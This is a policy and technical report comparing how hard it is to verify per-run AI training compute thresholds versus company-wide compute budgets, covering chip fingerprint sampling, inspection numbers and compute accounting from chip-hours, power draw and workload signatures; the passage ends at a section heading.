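# Accounting for all of a developer's AI compute versus detecting only large training runs: the monitoring burden compared

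## The two monitoring tasks and what each has to prove

Building the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so many proposals would regulate AI through computing power, or "compute". A limit on compute can apply to each training run (a job that produces a model) or to everything a company or state computes over a year. To enforce a limit on single runs, inspectors need to notice one very large job, whereas a limit on the total requires a complete list of chips, a record of what each chip did, and an accurate total of that use.

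Adding up all of a developer's compute is clearly a bigger task than detecting only large training runs. It is harder to say how much bigger, because the tasks overlap. A company with a secret data centre can evade either limit.

### Terms and units

Training a model means feeding it large amounts of data while a program adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the finished model, such as to answer a customer's question. Training usually starts with pre-training on an enormous body of text, followed by post-training. Post-training now includes a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed.

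One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so a count of FLOP measures an amount of computing, while FLOP/s measures a chip's speed. The two are easy to confuse, even in careful policy writing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the threshold in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, in operations per second, although the bill's threshold was a total. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s, which comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP over a week. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for a job.

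That sum assumes a chip runs at full speed all week, which real jobs do not achieve. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to operations the job needs. Data centres usually bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip in use for one hour. Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires both the chip's peak speed and the MFU.

The operator is the company or state that runs the chips and has to show that it complies. Some papers call it the "Prover", a term from computer security. The verifier is the regulator, inspectorate or rival state that checks the operator's compliance. Jobs the operator has reported to the verifier are declared work, and all others are undeclared.

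### The two limits

A per-run threshold rule either forbids any single training run that uses more than a set number of FLOP or only requires the developer to report it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, bans training runs above a "Strict Threshold", requires a report and approval for runs above a lower "Monitored Threshold", and allows smaller runs without oversight. It sets a separate strict limit for post-training runs.

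An entity-wide budget limits the total compute that one company or state may use across all its jobs over a set period. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calls this a "FLOP cap" and gives the example of 10^21 FLOP a month. The allowance would renew at regular intervals or after an audit. Barnett distinguishes this from a "hardware cap", which limits the chips an actor may own and use. For example, a hardware cap of 5,000 trillion FLOP/s would allow five Nvidia H100s.

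Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. (The figures in this paragraph and the next are original calculations.) Over a year, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, the fleet could perform about 3.15 × 10^27 FLOP at peak speed, or about 1.26 × 10^27 at 40% utilisation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would use about 8% of the latter figure. The whole fleet would finish such a run in 29 days, and a quarter of the fleet would need almost four months. In billing terms, the run would use about 69 million of the operator's 876 million chip-hours for the year.

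The 40% utilisation figure is somewhat high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, bases its cost estimates on 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At 20%, the same fleet delivers only 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and the 10^26 FLOP run is 16% of that total. So a verifier who knows the exact number of chips but cannot tell 20% utilisation from 40% knows the total compute only to within a factor of two.

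A fleet of 100,000 chips is no longer unusual. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so a fleet of this size would hold about half a percent of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Why some people want the wider limit

At 40% utilisation the example operator could complete twelve runs in a year, each just short of 10^26 FLOP, without crossing the threshold. This need not be alarming in itself, because twelve separate models do not add up to one model twelve times the size. The more serious worry is that a developer could split a single effort into pieces. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that, under schemes that cap how many chips can work together, a developer could divide one run into sub-tasks that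 each respect the cap. Newer methods of training across distant sites make this easier because they need far less communication between chips. The paper concludes that such caps make sense only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total compute over time.

Developers can also start with a model below the threshold and improve it by training it further, enlarging it, or using it to teach a new model, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They estimate that reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They propose keeping the threshold but counting more compute towards it. For example, fine-tuning (further training on selected data) would count once it passes 15% of the original training compute. That would close some of the gap without a budget, but the verifier would have to trace a model's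 lineage across several jobs.

Research experiments are a larger omission. The run that produces a released model is only the last step of its development, and according to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, a pattern that also appears at other labs. An inspector who measured only final runs could even record a decline while the developer's total research and development compute grew. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research and development compute went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

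OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, owed its gains to reinforcement learning after pre-training and to longer computation when answering. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that thresholds set before such "reasoning models" existed would not have captured them, although they were plainly at the frontier. The clearest case is the small version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, yet it could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They also ask whether training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, whether a failed run that had to restart counts twice, and whether all use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release.

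A budget on all compute makes those questions irrelevant, because everything counts toward it. But Ball does not advocate such a budget. He wants the law to apply to companies instead of models, and the sample statute that he and Ramakrishnan offer covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That figure determines which developers the law covers and does not cap their spending or compute. Ball is dismissive of limiting compute within the domestic economy. The argument that model thresholds are obsolete supports looking at the whole company, but capping the company's compute requires a further argument.

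People who want to slow AI development as such do supply one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a durable halt has to address algorithms and data as well as compute, because progress in one can undo a restriction on another. Better algorithms come largely from research, which requires experiments. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, makes a milder proposal that if automated AI research passes a risk threshold, policy should encourage companies to move resources from it to inference, new applications or safety work. A rule with that purpose would restrict compute for research but not for inference.

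### The case for staying with single runs

A threshold on very large training runs affects few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that only a few can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the regulatory burden on the industry is low and falls mainly on them. Such runs are also hard to overlook because they take months and use a large part of a company's chips. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and that outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning the details of the work. They want the threshold only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer testing. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also prefers "at present" to combine compute thresholds with other measures rather than use developer-level thresholds.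 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges most of the same advantages but advises against using training compute alone.

Some of this is now out of date. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers were putting post-training at 10% to 20% of the total and expected the share to grow. Belfield acknowledged assuming that capability would continue to come mainly from scale, and conceded that large algorithmic improvements or advances in distributed training would weaken the case.

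A better objection to the wider limit is that it may not restrain research unless it is extremely tight. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind each innovation from the original papers. About half would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute that trained the 2019 model GPT-2. Belfield puts that compute at 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than two millionths of what the example fleet delivers in a year (an original calculation), which is too little for any scheme that adds up a company's compute to detect.

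Barnett's figures understate how much a compute budget would constrain research. They cover only published experiments, leaving out failures, and they describe one innovation at a time, whereas a budget would limit the total compute for everything a company tries. Compute requirements are also rising, and if the trend holds, the median innovation that needs more than negligible compute will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Even so, a budget looks suited to limiting research overall but not to stopping any particular experiment. If the aim is only to find and test the most capable new models, a per-run threshold that counts post-training seems adequate and much less intrusive.

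### The four checks

What would a verifier actually have to establish under each rule? The most useful breakdown comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They divide verification into four checks:

- Accuracy: the declared work ran as the operator claims.
- Properties: the declared work, if the claims about it are true, complies with the rule.
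- Completeness: the known data centres did nothing else on a large scale.
- Hidden sites: the operator has no undeclared data centres, and no large scattered collection of chips, that it could use for violations.

If all four hold, compliance follows, because there is no large use of compute that is undeclared or non-compliant. A cheat will target the check least likely to catch it, so the whole system is only as strong as its weakest check. An operator could also split a violation, hiding half of it in a known data centre and half in a secret one. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing a margin for this, for example by setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit.

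"Large scale" here means thousands of high-end chips over several months. For the example operator, 5,000 chips for three months would be 1.25% of the year's chip-hours. Baker and colleagues exclude smaller uses partly because checking them would mean intruding on ordinary computing, and partly because methods that rely on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from noise. This exclusion hardly matters for a per-run threshold, but it does for a budget, because small jobs count towards the total whether or not anyone can detect them individually.

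The table applies the four checks to four rules. The row on chips owned follows Baker and colleagues directly, and the row on training and research draws on their treatment of rules about development. The rest is this report's own extension.

| Rule | Accuracy | Properties | Completeness | Hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run threshold | Yes, for runs that might exceed the limit | Yes: size of each run | Enough to exclude one large run | Yes, for sites able to host such a run |
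| Budget on all compute | Amounts only | Only that the total is within budget | Yes, including the sum of small jobs | Yes: hidden chips add to the total |
| Budget on training and research only | Yes, or a separate way to tell research from other work | Yes: type and amount of work | Yes, including the sum of small jobs | Yes: hidden chips could do research |
| Cap on chips owned | No | No | No | Yes, together with a declaration of chips owned |

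The cap on chips owned is by far the simplest to verify. Compliance doesn't depend on how the operator uses its chips, so the verifier only has to collect declarations of ownership and search for hidden chips. Such a cap also limits yearly compute. The operator with 100,000 H100s cannot exceed 3.15 × 10^27 FLOP in a year however it uses them, so a yearly compute budget would require usage records only if it were below that figure.

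A budget that covers only training and research is the hardest to verify, because someone has to separate those jobs from inference. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier need not confirm every claim about inference if it has another way to establish how much compute went to development. For example, cloud providers might classify the jobs, or some chips might sit in small fixed groups whose connections make them impractical for training.

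It is unclear how well the shortcut would work in current practice. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and an AI agent that writes code for a research team is technically doing inference, but for research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) acknowledges that enforcement needs a meaningful distinction between inference, safety research and capabilities research. It also cites the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering, which says the company plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An operator that works this way may have no ready breakdown to hand over, even if it is willing to.

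Every row includes the search for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as thresholds fall, this search will fail before other parts of enforcement, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many more candidates to examine. Work on monitoring known clusters does not help find hidden ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes to monitor the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, excludes undeclared chips from its scope. Both rules require the search, but hidden chips are a bigger problem for a budget than for a per-run threshold, because even chips too few for a large run add to the total.

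The two tasks differ most inside the known data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the absence of a large training run on known compute as a verification goal in its own right. Proving that absence can also require some accounting, but the verifier is looking for a job of a certain size. A run of 10^26 FLOP has to occupy something like 25,000 of the example operator's chips for almost four months, so an inspector who examines a modest number of chips at random has a fair chance of finding one that was used in the run. A verifier checking a compute budget has no single large job to look for, because the compute that exceeds the budget may be spread across thousands of ordinary jobs.

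## Sampling models: how many chips must be inspected to catch one large run

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives the first detailed scheme for catching a large training run by inspecting a random sample of chips. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is working on. If inspectors later find even one chip in the sample with a fingerprint from a forbidden run, that is enough to prove the violation.

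### How a chip becomes evidence

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread its parameters, or "weights", over many chips, and each chip holds an up-to-date piece throughout training. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the work at random moments and copies that piece into the operator's storage. It also computes a hash of the piece, a short code that in practice only that exact data could produce, and stores the hash on the chip or sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The hash alone does not reveal the weights. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

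An inspector can't learn about a training run from a piece of the model alone, so the operator also keeps a transcript of each run: the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the model saved along the way. When an inspector finds a hash, the operator must produce a transcript that leads to it. The verifier then picks a few stretches of the transcript and reruns each one, starting from one saved copy and checking that the result comes close to the next. The verifier can't require an exact match because small hardware errors make even identical runs diverge. A transcript that passes shows how much compute had gone into the model when the chip saved the hash.

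An operator with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but most such attacks leave visible damage, so inspectors have to see the chips in person. At the data centre or a neutral site, the inspector confirms that the serial number is the one requested, reads the hashes and looks for tampering.

### The sampling equation

Let q be the chance that one randomly chosen chip gives the run away. Shavit's equation for the number of inspections is then:

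q = [H / (a × T × C)] × [1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)]

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (Tₘ / T)

- s is the number of chips the verifier inspects in each monitoring period.
- Tₘ is the length of that period in days, and also the longest acceptable delay between the end of a run and its discovery.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- p is the probability of catching the run.
- H is the threshold in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
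- C is the number of chips the operator owns.
- f is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

To perform H FLOP in T days, the operator needs at least H / (a × T) chips, and dividing by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. That chip must also have saved a fingerprint. It saves them at random times, so the chance that it saved none in Tₘ days is e^(−f × Tₘ), and the chance that it saved at least one is 1 − e^(−f × Tₘ). Multiplying this by the chance that the chip took part gives q.

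The chance that all s inspections miss the run is (1 − q)^s. If the run lasts several monitoring periods, the inspections are repeated in each one, so the exponent becomes s × T / Tₘ. Requiring the chance of a complete miss to be at most 1 − p, taking logarithms and solving for s gives the equation.

### One run among 100,000 chips

Suppose the run uses 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, the operator owns 100,000 H100s, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days. Shavit assumes that an H100 performs 10^15 FLOP/s and saves a fingerprint every ten days on average. The run needs 1.47 million chip-days, or 49,000 chips for 30 days, which is 49% of the fleet. About 95% of those chips will have saved a fingerprint by the end, so the share of the fleet holding evidence of the run, q, is about 47%. Two inspections would miss the run 29% of the time, three 15% and four 8%, so inspecting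 four chips a month is enough to meet the 90% target.

Before rounding to whole chips, the equation gives 3.7 inspections a month, or about 45 a year, while Shavit's table gives 60 a year. The difference comes from a common approximation that replaces −log(1 − q) with q, which is accurate when the run occupies a small fraction of the fleet but not when it occupies half. Using this approximation in the equation reproduces the 60. That result is an original calculation, as are the other figures in this subsection that are not in Shavit's table.

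The higher figure is safer because an operator could spread the same run over a year and use only 4,000 chips at a time. Shavit shows that stretching a run lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because the smaller group of chips goes through more rounds of inspection. But that result covers runs on up to a fifth of the fleet, and the month-long run uses almost half. Four inspections a month would catch the month-long run 92% of the time and the year-long one only 85%. With five a month, or 60 a year, the figures are 96% and 90%. A verifier who does not know how fast the operator will work should therefore use the table's number.

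Shavit also assumes that every chip runs at its peak speed. In a real run, slower chips would take more chip-time, making the run easier to catch. At 40% utilisation, the month-long run would need 122,500 chips, more than this operator owns.

A fingerprint from the first H FLOP of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there and stayed within the legal limit. Only fingerprints from after that point count, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, in this case 2.54 × 10^26 FLOP. He regards a smaller violation as tolerable, since models improve slowly with extra compute. A verifier who disagrees can set H to half the legal limit, which raises the requirement from 45 inspections a year to about 106. Going from 90% to 99% confidence would double the sample. At this scale, neither change adds many inspections.

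### From one operator to the whole world

Several operators could pool their chips. Suppose ten operators with 100,000 H100s each contribute 4,900 chips apiece to the month-long run. Four inspections a month at one operator would have a 17% chance of catching the run, and four a month at all ten would have an 85% chance (original calculations). Shavit addresses pooling by treating all operators as one operator that owns every chip in the world.

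Shavit warns that pooling chips across operators takes many more samples. The total does rise, to about 12,000 inspections a year to catch the same run among 20.2 million H100s, but the rate per chip hardly changes. An operator with 100,000 chips would account for about 60 of those inspections, the same number as in Shavit's table for that operator alone. The extra sampling is therefore not much of an obstacle. It is harder to get every operator, including those in rival states, to accept inspections at the same rate.

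Shavit estimated how many inspectors would be needed worldwide to catch training runs above about 10^25 FLOP. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which was more than five times the world's stock in 2022. A 90% chance of detection within 30 days would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The rate per inspector is a guess, and Shavit urged companies to practise inspections partly to get better cost figures. The estimate also leaves out the computing needed to rerun parts of training transcripts.

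The fleet he imagined is no longer far-fetched. Koopmanschap and Barten give a worldwide total of 20.2 million chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. The total agrees with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which uses sales estimates to put all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Those estimates leave many owners unidentified.

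The confusion mostly does not affect the sampling equation, because chip speed and the number of chips appear in it only as a product. 20 million H100s and 10 million chips of twice the speed therefore require the same number of inspections. If the fleet is mixed, inspectors should sample chips in proportion to their speed. A smaller mismatch remains, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines the unit by a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, while Shavit uses 16-bit speed.

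The table treats the whole stock as 20.2 million H100s and keeps Shavit's other settings. All its figures are original calculations.

| Threshold H (FLOP) | Inspections a year | Inspectors at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1,500 | 2 |
| 10^26 | 15,000 | 15 |
| 10^25 | 154,000 | 154 |
| 10^24 | 1.5 million | 1,500 |
| 10^22 | 154 million | 154,000 |

Guaranteeing detection at the threshold itself, instead of at twice the threshold, would double the table's figures. The figures also rise in proportion to the world's stock of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that this stock tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. If that happened, the figures should already be about three times as high.

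Every row corresponds to a threshold under discussion. In the proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, outright bans start at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Sampling suits the upper end of that range very well. At 10^24, the strict limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence, it would take five times as many inspectors as the IAEA had. The same treaty requires monitoring from 10^22, where sampling is impractical. Four H100s could finish a run of that size in a month, so inspectors would have to examine nearly half of all chips every month, even if they never looked at the same chip twice. The treaty would instead gather chips into monitored facilities, which looks like the only realistic choice at that threshold.

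### Estimating a total instead

For an entity-wide budget, the verifier might instead want to know what share of an operator's chip time went to training. It can pick a chip and a moment at random, find out whether that chip was training then, and repeat. The standard formula for the number of chip-moments to sample is n = 1.96² × x × (1 − x) / d², where x is the true share, d is the tolerable error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. In the worst case, a share of one half, it takes about 9,600 chip-moments to get within one percentage point and 385 to get within five. (All calculations in this subsection are original.) The formula does not depend on the size of the fleet, so the same sample would do for a thousand chips or for 20 million.

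Detecting a forbidden job requires far less sampling than measuring how much chip time goes to training. If the job takes up 1% of an operator's chip time, 299 checks, each of a random chip at a random moment, will find it at least once with 95% confidence. Estimating training's share of chip time to within one percentage point, with the same confidence, takes about 32 times as many checks.

The same percentage-point error in the estimated share of chip time represents more FLOP when there are more chips. For the operator with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, one percentage point of a year's chip time is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of a 10^26 FLOP run. For the world's 20.2 million, it is about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 25 such runs. Halving the error requires a sample four times as large.

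Even so, ten inspectors could examine 9,600 chips in a year at Shavit's rate. The logs would also hold far more fingerprints than the verifier needs, since 100,000 chips that each save one every ten days produce 3.65 million a year. Most of the work of verifying a budget is therefore finding out what the chip was really doing for each fingerprint, rather than drawing the sample.

A verifier looking for one large run can tolerate many unreadable fingerprints. If a tenth are unreadable, 11% more inspections restore the original chance of detecting the run, provided that the operator cannot choose which fingerprints fail. In an estimate of total training compute, the unreadable tenth leaves ten percentage points of uncertainty, because anywhere from none to all of it may have been training, and more inspections do not reduce that uncertainty.

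Wrong readings are worse still. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers, programs that sort jobs by their power use and similar signals, have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. If they make mistakes equally often in both directions, an operator that spends 10% of its chip time on training would appear to spend 14%, and a bigger sample would only make the 14% more precise. The verifier could correct for a known error rate, but those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator that disguises its work.

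To compare the total with the declared work, the verifier also has to match each reading to a job. Without a transcript, nobody can tell whether a piece of a model came from a large run or a small one. Under Shavit's scheme, the operator must therefore have a transcript ready for any training run an inspector might come across, however small. So the operator's training records would be much the same under a per-run threshold as under a budget. A budget's main extra burdens are that the verifier must trace thousands of fingerprints, instead of those on 60 chips, and that everything other than training must be recorded too.

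### Whether the fingerprints can be trusted

All of this depends on logging firmware that nobody has deployed at scale. Nvidia once used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, which is a loose precedent. But Ansari places proof of training among the least mature of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, and cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

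Chips sold before then would stay outside the scheme unless their makers could retrofit them. The old chips become a smaller share of the world's total as newer ones arrive, but they remain just as fast. One percent of the present stock, about 200,000 H100s, could complete a 10^26 run in two weeks at 40% utilisation (an original calculation).

The logging may also slow down training. In the worked case, 49,000 chips each save a fingerprint every ten days, so a chip somewhere in the run pauses about every 18 seconds. Shavit points out that the other chips may have to wait for it. If each pause stopped the whole run for one second, training would take about 6% longer (again an original calculation). Saving fingerprints less often would reduce the delay, but more of the inspected chips would hold no fingerprint.

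Baker and colleagues propose a method that needs no special chips. Devices vetted by both sides would record a random sample of the traffic inside a data centre, and the verifier would rerun parts of the declared work to check whether they match the recorded traffic. Large-scale undeclared work might show up because the declared jobs ran more slowly than they should have, or because the chips drew more power than those jobs needed.

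Even when a fingerprint is genuine, the verifier must still check that the training transcript behind it is genuine. Shavit builds on "proof of learning", which lets a developer show that it trained a particular model, but other researchers have found ways to fake such proofs. The problem he addresses is harder because the operator knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more than the run itself cost on inventing a false one. He leaves a provably secure method as an open problem, and suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

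An operator might also report one long run as a series of short ones, each starting from the model that the previous one produced. Both Shavit and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* propose preventing this by requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce. This works for pre-training but not for post-training, where the verifier would still have to trace the model back through the runs that produced it.

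The newest test of such record-checking is encouraging but small. For *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built software that records a fingerprint at every training step, links the records so that later changes are detectable, and replays a random few of the steps. They tested it on models of up to about 2 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. In their largest test, it increased running time by up to 19%, close to the 20% that Shavit gives as an example of an overhead operators would resist, in contrast to 1%. Liu and Sharma designed the method to make published research trustworthy. It can show that a declared run happened as described, but it cannot rule out other runs.

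### Chips outside the sample

Shavit saw no reliable way for firmware to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. He accepted that, until one exists, operators must be able to exempt some chips from logging, and he also wanted to exempt education and small research projects. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the operator lets the verifier monitor.

That concession can make the scheme ineffective for a large operator. A 10^26 FLOP run takes only about 8% of the example operator's yearly compute at 40% utilisation, so exempting 8,000 of its 100,000 H100s leaves enough compute for such a run (an original calculation). Shavit suggests restricting the connections between exempt chips so that they cannot train a large model together, though he leaves open how inspectors would confirm this afterwards. A cruder solution under a budget is to count the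 exempt chips as if they had run at full speed all year, which for 8,000 H100s comes to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This would count compute the operator never used, but the operator could not hide anything on those chips.

Random sampling also requires a complete list to sample from. An inspector who asks to see a certain serial number can discover that the operator has sold or moved the chip, but no number of such requests will turn up a chip that was never listed. Shavit would therefore start the list at the few plants that make all the advanced chips and record each change of owner from then on. Baker and colleagues would check the list by verifying the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction.

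## Accounting models: matching chip capacity to declared work, and how much error is tolerable

A verifier who cannot rely on chips to save fingerprints can work from totals instead: estimate everything the chips did, subtract the work the operator can prove, and see whether enough is left over to hide a violation. This is compute accounting, and it comes down to one subtraction:

unexplained remainder = estimated total − verified declared work

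*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) uses the term more narrowly, for estimating how much compute a cloud customer used on a given cluster. Even that estimate can rule out a large training run in some cases, because no single job can use more compute than the customer's total. For example, an operator with fewer than about 3,170 H100s could not finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year even at peak speed, so the verifier only has to count the chips. (Calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.) With a larger fleet, the total alone proves little, and the verifier also has to compare it with the declared work, which is the comparison Baker and colleagues have in mind.

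An operator hiding work benefits if the verifier underestimates the total or overestimates the declared work. It might claim to have answered customers' questions with a large model when it used a smaller one, and Baker and colleagues warn that small customers might not notice. The verifier must therefore check the declarations, for instance by re-running parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.

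### Why utilisation is the weak point

No meter shows how many operations a chip has performed. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the programming. Two chips that were both busy all day may have done very different amounts of computing.

Repeated operations complicate the accounting further. Training passes data forward through the model, then works backward to calculate how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes scarce memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them. MFU leaves out these repeated operations, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts them. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator declares a training run of 10^25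 FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP may be recomputation or a second, undeclared job.

Agreed conventions could remove some of the ambiguity. Ansari cites a proposal for seven compute accounting principles meant to make the rules harder to game, though its proponents concede that technical ambiguities still leave loopholes. Baker and colleagues offer three ways to match chip capacity to declared work, each of which handles utilisation differently.

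### Counting chip-hours and assuming efficient work

The simplest method measures the total in chip-hours. Electricity meters on the units that supply power to each server would show when the chips were active, and cameras and tamper-evident packaging would discourage cheating. Baker and colleagues think this part needs no significant research. The verifier then converts the declared work into chip-hours:

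chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × MFU)

The verifier assumes a high MFU, as if the operator had programmed every job well. The declared work then accounts for fewer chip-hours, which makes it harder for the operator to pass off undeclared work as inefficiency.

Suppose the operator with 100,000 H100s runs them all year at 40% utilisation and declares everything honestly, but the verifier assumes 50%. The declared 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP would then account for only 701 million of the 876 million chip-hours. The remaining 175 million would be enough, at 50% utilisation, for three runs of 10^26 FLOP, so an honest operator would appear to be hiding work. If instead the verifier assumes 40% and the operator secretly achieves 50%, the operator finishes its declared work early and has the same 175 million chip-hours left for three hidden runs.

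Baker and colleagues would reduce the error by setting the assumed MFU at the best level achievable in practice, based on records of similar jobs or a theoretical model of the hardware. The verifier could also help the operator reach that level, although between rival states this would mean handing over technology. Baker and colleagues note that about 50% is already common in training, but the ranges Epoch AI uses for its cost estimates are much lower. Under a 50% assumption, an honest operator running at 20% would leave 60% of its chip-hours unexplained. Some operators also have good reason to run below the maximum, because answering customers quickly can mean processing fewer requests at a time.

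Peak speed is an assumption too. A manufacturer that colluded with the operator could understate it, so the verifier might have to compare the chips with known ones or examine their circuits.

### Inferring operations from power

Every operation takes energy, so the verifier could instead measure the power the chips draw and estimate how many operations they performed. In Baker and colleagues' formula, the total is the power draw multiplied by the chip's energy efficiency at that moment, added up over the whole period. The declared side of the balance is:

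operations accounted for = declared model FLOP × (HFU / MFU)

The ratio of HFU to MFU is an allowance for repeated operations, and the strictest choice, 1, allows none. If a fleet performed 1.26 × 10^27 operations in a year and a third of them were repeats, a ratio of 1 would leave 4.2 × 10^26 operations unexplained. If the verifier allowed a ratio of 1.5, an operator that avoided repeats could hide the same number. The rules could forbid operators from exceeding an agreed ratio, but a ban on all repeats would make training considerably less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repeats, so the method works better for inference than for training.

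The harder part is energy efficiency, which changes with the number format, the clock speed, the traffic to and from memory, and even the numbers being multiplied. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing this uncertainty permits. They assume that the declared work really ran and that the meter is perfect. In simplified notation, their energy limit is:

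hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE] / r_hidden

D is the number of declared operations. Each takes between r_low and r_high of energy, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could take. ΔE is the uncertainty about energy spent on other things, such as cooling and idling. The operator runs its declared work as close to r_low as possible, but the verifier has to accept that it might have taken r_high, so the operator can use the difference for hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

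Kimpson and colleagues conclude from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that power readings alone bound hidden compute only loosely. Re-running the declared work to measure how much energy it actually uses tightens that bound considerably, but only if the verifier also knows the clock speed at which the operator ran it, and no method now in use establishes that speed.

Baker and colleagues add that a power reading may fit several explanations, such as a certain number of training operations or a different number of inference operations. An operator could exploit this by choosing explanations that make its chips look slow. In their example, one server can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while a second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims that each server did the job it is worse at, for a total of 100 operations of each job, when each server actually did the job it is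 better at, for a total of 200 of each. The verifier could counter this by accepting only explanations that assign work to servers efficiently.

### Matching physical signatures

The remaining method also counts active chip-hours but does not convert FLOP into time. It treats a chip-hour as explained if measurements from outside the chip, such as the pattern of power draw or data traffic, match what a verified job should produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an inspector read the code once while recording the pattern, then check only that the pattern stays the same. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests the idea on an Nvidia H200, including cases where training is hidden inside declared inference.

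The method needs no assumption about MFU, but the verifier must know what the job should look like. The verifier could learn this from a run of the job on trusted hardware, provided that nobody has tampered with that hardware. An operator might also compress a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving the expected pattern, then use the remaining chip-hours for hidden work. Baker and colleagues leave open how practical that would be.

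Signatures are useful alongside the chip-hour method because a programming improvement that raised MFU above the assumed level might also change the signature. But the strictest versions of the chip-hour and power methods conflict when applied to training, because maximum efficiency usually requires repeating some operations, which the strict power method forbids.

### How much error each rule can tolerate

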